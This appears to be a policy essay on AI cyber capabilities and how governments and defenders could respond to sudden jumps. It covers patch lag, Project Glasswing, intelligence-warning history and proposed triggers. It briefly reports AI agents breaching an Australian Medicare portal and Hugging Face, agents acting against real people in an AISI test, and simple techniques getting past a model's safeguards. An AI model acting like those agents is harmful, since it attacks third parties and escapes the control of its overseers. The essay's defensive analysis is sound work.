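Z.ai's GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability without equalling it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted such a model, so other measurements deserve more weight. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,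 report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. They put the lag at six to seven months, counting up to October, but it is about four to six if counted up to the release of the weights. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading models did better.

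Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, and that the gap had "broadly held". Mythos 5 was a modest advance on Mythos Preview, so an open-weight equal of the April model existed by November, near the end of the projected window. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached this level even though, as *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports, Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The cuts may have had some effect. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the model was only 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability on 3 December, although that figure comes from different tests.

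The projection was therefore about right, but one correct projection doesn't show that the lag is stable. GPT-6 Astra was in use by October, so if the lag holds, defenders can expect an open-weight model that matches it by about May 2027 at the latest.

### Patches, old equipment and laws

In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet. Maintainers of open-source projects had fixed only 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had told them about, and some asked the company to slow down.

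A patch protects people only once they install it. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches looked at serious flaws in internet-facing devices such as firewalls and VPN gateways, which organisations try hard to keep up to date. They took a median of 32 days to fix these flaws fully, and fixed only about 54% of them within the year. Writing and installing a patch therefore takes roughly 46 days when things go well.

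Laws are much slower. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, after the governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and took effect almost a year later. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products. Most of the act's duties apply only from December 2027.

| Response | Days needed | Usable lead time if exposure came on 30 April | Usable lead time if exposure came on 28 August |
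|---|---|---|---|
| Write and install a patch | About 46 | −23 | 97 |
| Pass a law as fast as SB 53 | About 360 | −337 | −217 |
| Pass a law as fast as the Cyber Resilience Act | About 1,900 | About −1,900 | About −1,800 |

Even the figure of 97 days is optimistic, because it depends on somebody having found and reported the flaw on 7 April. It is also for one patch rather than thousands. Anthropic estimated that its scans of open-source code up to May had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If maintainers kept fixing 75 every six weeks, they would need about six years to fix them all. Anthropic expected them to speed up, because it follows the industry's convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after reporting it, and most of those deadlines had not yet passed.

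Patches can also help attackers. Firefox developers publish fixes in the browser's source code before they ship the update to users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Users are exposed between the publication of the fix and the update, and they can do little to shorten that time.

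Old equipment takes even longer to fix. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told the Council on Foreign Relations that power plants and water systems often go years without updates, because new software may not work with the rest of the plant and one failure can set off others. Hospitals have a similar problem with scanners and other machines that outlast their software. A hospital that replaces its machines on a rolling ten-year schedule will replace only about 4% of them in five months.

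Governments can act within days when they already have the legal power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order may have slowed some attackers, but it also took away some of the time defenders had to use the models to find flaws in their own systems.

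### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic responded to the shortage of time by giving selected defenders the model first. By 22 May about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated serious. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

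The project worked best for organisations that write their own software and can pay people to repair it. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who had to check each report before fixing anything. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an audit for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws almost five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings, fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even the higher number is under 2% of the total. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the time of the audit.

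The percentage makes the project look worse than it was. Many of the findings were unchecked, some were surely mistaken, and the ledger does not seem to count what partners fixed in their own code. But the headline numbers that made the project look good were inflated. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it on the details. He was right about the patches. The secrecy protected unpatched software, but it also left outsiders unable to judge how well the head start was used.

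The first partners were mostly large technology companies, with a few others such as JPMorgan Chase. Utilities and hospitals, which need the most time, had to wait. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of the company's announcement. Those that joined at the start of June had less than three months before GLM-5.3, while the first partners had almost five. In April the White House had reportedly cited national security in urging Anthropic not to widen access, so the company was not solely responsible for the delay.

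Running out of time did not bring immediate disaster. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, because little changed in the month after GLM-5.3 appeared. In late October a burst of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", made Lambert more nervous but did not change the basic argument. However, the quiet month is weak evidence about an April leak, because by September defenders had already had five months to repair their most important systems. Attackers also need time to turn a new tool into a campaign. The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence too, since defenders may have found many of the flaws first.

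### Responses for weeks, months and a year

The groupings below are rough, and a well-run organisation could move some items up a row.

| Notice | What defenders can finish | What they can only start |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Install existing patches on systems that face the internet; require a second login step; keep full logs; put emergency staff on call | Searching their own code for unknown flaws |
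| Months | Find and fix the worst flaws in their own code; shorten the update cycle; separate old equipment from the internet | Clearing the backlog in open-source software |
| A year | Pass a narrow law; replace the few most exposed machines; train more people to check and repair flaws | Replacing most old equipment; rewriting software that everyone depends on |

In April 2026 the safe choice was to assume that the warning gave organisations weeks to prepare. An organisation that assumed this and turned out to have five months lost little, because it could go on to the measures in the next row of the table. One that planned around Anthropic's figure of six months and started with a long review would still have been working on the review when GPT-5.5 appeared. Quick measures are also easier to start on time if officials have agreed beforehand what will trigger them.

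A defence that takes three years to put in place has to be justified by the general trend, because a warning five months ahead comes too late. The case for it is stronger than the odds of a jump in any one season suggest. If each leading model has an independent 7% chance of making a jump, and eight such models are released a year, the chance of at least one jump in three years is about 83%. Slow defences are also useful without a jump, because ordinary progress would have produced a model like Mythos Preview between about seven and 17 months later, according to the two estimates of how far ahead of the trend it was. That delay hardly matters to a hospital that replaces its machines every ten years. It needs to buy machines that it can update and keep them on a separate network, starting with the next one it orders.

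## Which institutions would reduce surprise

Governments often respond to a surprise by reorganising. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that reorganisation can't prevent strategic intelligence failures, because evidence stays ambiguous, analysts hedge, and reforms decay once the shock has passed. He also thought that most of the usual remedies create new problems. Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, reviews his examples. If analysts always assume the worst, leaders grow less sensitive to real threats. Merging agencies may reduce rivalry, but one mistaken view can then prevail more easily. A leader who receives competing assessments can pick the convenient one. Colleagues may also ignore an appointed dissenter because they know that person was assigned to disagree.

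Reform can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent every warning failure. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a serious warning failure each year, and better institutions cut that to 5%. Over 30 years, the expected number of failures halves from 3 to 1.5, although the chance of at least one falls only from 96% to 79%.

Betts's argument also fits some failures better than others. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes from Betts's work the claim that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. That was only partly true of Mythos Preview, because outsiders had almost no evidence about the model itself until late March. Giving government testers access to a model creates evidence, and is easier than changing how leaders think.

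### Warning offices and appointed dissenters

The October 1973 war is a good test of organisational remedies because it surprised both Israel and the United States, which had different institutions. After the war, the historian Avi Shlaim proposed six reforms for Israel, including a central evaluation unit and more independence for civilian intelligence. Betts matched each proposal with something the United States had already tried. Yet American intelligence also misjudged the war, calling major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future" in its regular warning report on 4 October.

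American warning offices have also struggled to survive. The National Indications Center, set up in the 1950s to watch for a Soviet attack, closed in 1975. A smaller Strategic Warning Staff replaced it, and in the late 1970s the intelligence agencies added a senior officer for warning. They abolished that post in 2011, reasoning that every analyst should be responsible for warning. In 1978 a defender of the Strategic Warning Staff called it the CIA director's "insurance" against another Pearl Harbor, but such insurance seems wasteful when nothing happens. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that a government can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. A warning office for AI would be easier to defend if it also did something useful in years without a sudden jump, such as publishing how far each new model's hacking ability was from the trend.

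The CIA's attempt to appoint a devil's advocate failed at the proposal stage. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how CIA director William Colby called for an "automatic challenge" to the consensus three weeks after the October 1973 war began. His staff took a year to produce a proposal. Managers objected that a person playing a role drifts towards extreme positions, and that policymakers would not know what to do with a second opinion nobody believed. The staff noticed that managers preferred the versions least likely to have any effect. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise, under which a senior officer would argue the other side only on unusually important or contested papers, or where a mistake would have serious consequences. Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided.

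The agency tried again two days after the attacks of September 2001, when its director ordered a "Red Cell" to write deliberately unconventional papers. The Red Cell had been in place for a year by the time of the mistaken estimate on Iraqi weapons, but having official dissenters did not make analysts question why they thought Saddam was hiding weapons. This doesn't prove that dissent is useless, because the Red Cell's job was to provoke thought, not to check estimates.

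Israel went further after 1973, when its military intelligence set up a permanent review department, known by an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely". Its staff could challenge any assessment and send their objections to senior commanders. The department still existed in 2023, when the army believed that Hamas was deterred. According to Israeli press reports, the department's head questioned that belief in writing that September. If so, he did his job and commanders did not act on his objection, as Betts would have predicted.

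In AI testing, dissenters can ask for an experiment, such as the Firefox exploit test, instead of writing a paper, an option these units mostly lacked. It is reasonable to follow Colby's compromise and run such a test when being wrong would have serious consequences.

### Sharing information after 2001

The reforms after the September 11 attacks tried to break down barriers between agencies. In 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. In the summer of 2009, *US Intelligence Support to Decision Making* (Peterson 2009) concluded that the reforms were useful but left problems inherent in the system unsolved. Later that year, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, which failed to detonate properly. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him, and the warning had reached counterterrorism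 analysts. A White House review found that agencies had shared the relevant information but nobody had put it together or followed it up.

Wider sharing also made leaks easier. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that many thousands of people could use. The State Department then cut its database off from that network.

The same trade-off applies to AI. If each organisation that holds a list of unpatched flaws has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 87% with 200. Officials can reduce the risk by giving each organisation only the information it needs. For example, a finance ministry needs to know that a model is eight months ahead of the trend, but only a program's maintainers need the details of its flaws.

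### What exists for AI in December 2026

| Arrangement | Information it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | Its own tests of models that developers choose to submit, some before release | It has no legal power to demand a model |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States | Tests under voluntary agreements | Developers can decline |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Threats, flaws and worrying capabilities, shared among six companies | Non-members, including Chinese developers |
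| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | A jump with no incident; models below the computing threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A jump with no incident |
| European Union's AI Act | Notice within two weeks that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations; serious incidents | The notice concerns computing power, not hacking ability |
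| White House accord | Findings of auditors and board committees | Voluntary, and limited to six companies |

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below California's threshold, so a company could build a model that sets records at hacking without having to report it to the state. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it should cover more models with strong hacking ability, but it will also cover many ordinary ones.

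The main federal arrangement in the United States comes from an executive order on testing advanced models, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Newsday (2026) describes a voluntary process in which the government can examine a model for up to a month before public release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that drafts had set 90 days, and that the order also encourages developers to give some operators of critical infrastructure early access. CGTN (2026) reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to run a clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix software flaws.

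A period starting a month before public release would have begun too late for Mythos Preview. The first public model of that class came out on 9 June, so the month would have started on 10 May, almost five weeks after Mythos Preview's restricted release. If the restricted release had counted, the month would have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic began using the model internally. The 90 days in the earlier drafts would then have started on 7 January, before that internal use began, so Anthropic would probably have had to delay the launch.

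Outsiders can't easily judge how well the process works. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) on 9 September, a coalition asked the president to release the framework, which the government was keeping confidential. Keeping a model's weaknesses secret is sensible, but if the rules are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a company broke them by skipping the tests.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January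 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors' findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "police yourselves". That is fair so far, though an auditor with good access could still find things that a testing institute never sees.

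The Frontier Model Forum would rather improve these channels than add new ones. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. He asked for clearer guidance on what rivals may share under antitrust and export law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. Those requests are reasonable, but such channels already existed in the spring of 2026, when many policymakers were caught unprepared.

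### A signal that took months to arrive

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

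The breach was more valuable as a warning than the damage suggests. It came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and before AISI reported in August that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. Officials in Canberra had to interpret both events without knowing that something similar had already happened to them.

Part of such a delay can come before anyone knows there is something to report. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Reporting deadlines usually start at discovery, so shortening this part of the delay requires better monitoring of the agents. Existing laws would not obviously have helped either. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the report would have gone to an office in California. A rule requiring developers to tell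 the victim's government within, say, 72 hours of discovery would fill this gap. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned after the Hugging Face intrusion that policymakers and the public might be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg", and the Medicare case soon supported that suspicion.

### Proposals for doing better

| Proposal | Stage it repairs | Main cost | Likely objectors | Evidence that it works |
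|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly AI risks council | Interpreting evidence and passing it on | Senior people's time; more false alarms | Companies that fear exposing secrets to rivals | Less time between an incident and a recorded decision |
| Mandatory notice of jumps | Collecting evidence | Slower launches; risk of leaks | Opponents of regulation | Outside testers rarely find a jump that nobody reported |
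| Triggers tied to actions | Deciding | Wasted effort when a trigger misfires | Officials who want to keep their discretion | Action starts within the agreed number of days |
| Forecasting and scoring unit | Estimating what comes next | A small staff with access to test results | Companies and agencies whose forecasts it would grade | Its forecasts beat a simple trend line |
| Rehearsed response plans | Responding | Time taken from ministers and operators | Departments that would have to delegate authority | Faster decisions in successive exercises |

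Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, made the most developed proposal in an essay that the Oman Observer published in August 2026 as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. Each week, technical leaders from the main American AI companies would meet top intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and Chinese models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what to do now if it were true. A classified assessment would set out the evidence for and against each scenario and the gaps in that evidence. It would go to one White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

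Naming one official addresses the weakness the underwear bomb exposed, when everybody had the information but nobody was responsible for acting on it. Easterly bases the idea on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA brought rival companies together to share threat information. She admits the collaborative was imperfect, and says it lacked the regular meetings and decisions with consequences that the council would have.

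Asking for the most dangerous story every week risks the problem Betts saw in worst-case analysis. Even if only 5% of quiet weeks produced a false alarm, the council would have about a 93% chance of at least one in a year. It should attach a probability to each story and keep a record. Easterly says the council needs no new law, which is true of the meetings, but the official could order government agencies to test a model only if its developer had agreed to hand it over. An American council also might not have told Australia about its portal.

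In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) propose a more modest option for Australia, a small group inside the existing intelligence assessment office that would brief cabinet ministers every quarter on how risks interact, with an independent review after two years. Such a group would be cheaper than a separate centre and harder for the rest of the system to ignore. But quarterly briefings are too infrequent for AI. If ministers had been briefed on 23 February 2026, the day before Anthropic started using Mythos Preview, their next briefing would have been in late May.

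**Notice before use.** A law could require developers to run a fixed exploit test before they start using a new model widely inside the company, and to tell the government if the result is more than six months ahead of the trend. Anthropic would then have had to give notice of Mythos Preview by 24 February, 14 to 33 days before the briefings it gave voluntarily. The law must require the test itself, because a duty only to report known results would reward companies for not testing. Political opposition is a considerable obstacle. Easterly (2026), in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*, recounts that Trump dropped an earlier order on pre-release review hours before he was due to sign it, because he worried that it would hold back American companies. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote around then that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America".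 A confidential notice containing one number would be a light burden by most standards, but having to wait for the government's answer before proceeding would be a heavier one.

**Triggers.** Even a prompt notice achieves little if officials then wait for certainty. Wirtz, in *The key to intelligence success*, observes that by the time things are clear, it is generally too late to act effectively. Officials can limit this by deciding in advance what they will do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, recommend triggers based on observable facts. One of their examples is AI systems automating more than half of AI research, at which point planners would have to revise any assumption that progress will be slow. For hacking, a set of triggers might look like this:

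| Observation | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's exploit test is more than six months ahead of the trend | Government testers get access and repeat the test | 7 days |
| They confirm the result | Operators of essential services install outstanding patches on systems exposed to the internet; makers of widely used software get early access | 14 days |
| An open-weight model reaches the same level | Operators assume that criminals have it and take unpatchable equipment off the internet | 30 days |

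If eight leading models appear a year and each has a 7% chance of making a jump, the first trigger would correctly fire about once every two years. If the test also wrongly reported a jump for 5% of ordinary models, the trigger would misfire about once every two and a half years. Two in five alarms would then be false, which is tolerable because the first response is only to repeat the test.

Triggers become outdated, as California's computing threshold shows, so each needs a review date. Officials will also be tempted to explain away an inconvenient result. They should be free to overrule a trigger, but only if they give a reason in writing, so that a later inquiry could see who decided to wait.

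Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose progress they predict. They also note that decision-makers have historically made little use of forecasts, partly because a probability alone doesn't tell them whether any action would change it. A forecasting unit could address this problem by tying its questions to the triggers. For example, it could estimate the chance that the next release will set off the first trigger, with and without an extra month of testing.

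The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, barely penalises a forecaster who always rules out a rare event. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is one if the event happened and zero if it didn't, so lower is better. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of being wrong only twice. Over those 48 years, a flat 0% forecast scores 0.042, only slightly worse than the 0.040 for a flat 4%. Someone who said 30% before the two wars and 3% otherwise would have scored 0.021. A unit that forecasts rare jumps should therefore publish its score next to that of a constant forecast, and also use a rule that heavily penalises anyone who says 0% and is wrong. Even then, it might take a decade of releases to show that the unit had real skill.

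**Rehearsal.** Coyne and colleagues want the cabinet to agree in advance which officials may act without its approval and how serious an emergency must be before they can, and then to rehearse. The exercises would combine several crises, such as a cyberattack during a trade dispute, because real emergencies often overlap. They would measure how long decisions take and count officials who escalate too early as well as too late. This is a good design, since an exercise that rewarded only speed would train people to overreact. It also gives results every year, whether or not a jump occurs. Getting ministers to attend would be difficult, because their time is limited, which was one of Betts's main reasons for thinking that reforms fail.

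A government should probably adopt the notice first, because the largest gap before April was a lack of evidence, and the other measures depend on evidence. But the notice would help little without triggers, which don't require the companies' permission.

### The case for resilience

Some scholars and officials would spend the money on responding to surprise instead. Coyne and colleagues argue that governments can't eliminate surprise but can stop it from turning into defeat, and that they should judge themselves by how fast they decide and recover rather than how well they predict.

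Standing defences can reduce damage as much as warnings do. Suppose warnings arrive in time for half of all jumps and halve the damage when they do. They would reduce total damage by 25%. A defence that reduces damage by 25% every time does just as well without any forecasting, and it also works against attackers who use stolen passwords and old flaws.

The speed of attackers is another argument for resilience. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The latest figure probably exaggerates the fall, because the data include only flaws that attackers have already exploited, and slow exploits of recent flaws have yet to appear. But even 23 days is too short for most operators of industrial equipment. In a 2024 survey of 150 such organisations, only 15% installed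 patches monthly or more often. No realistic warning system will make up for such slow patching, so IAPS recommends preventing flaws while developers are writing the software, when one fix can protect thousands of users. The government could encourage this by buying only software that meets secure development standards.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* takes a similar view but proposes a shorter timetable. It urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, and recommends that the government help decide what to patch first.

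Resilience still needs warning, because nobody can fix everything and maintainers already have years of reported flaws to work through. A test that shows models getting much better at attacking browsers, for instance, is a reason to repair browsers before printers. Testing is also cheap by comparison, at about $2,000 for a dozen runs of Britain's hardest range. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend both resilience and warning, which seems right given the costs.

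Betts's objection about decay also applies to resilience. In April 2026, as Mythos Preview appeared, IAPS was asking Congress to restore funding for the centre that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity, and to renew a 2015 law on sharing threat information that was due to expire in September.
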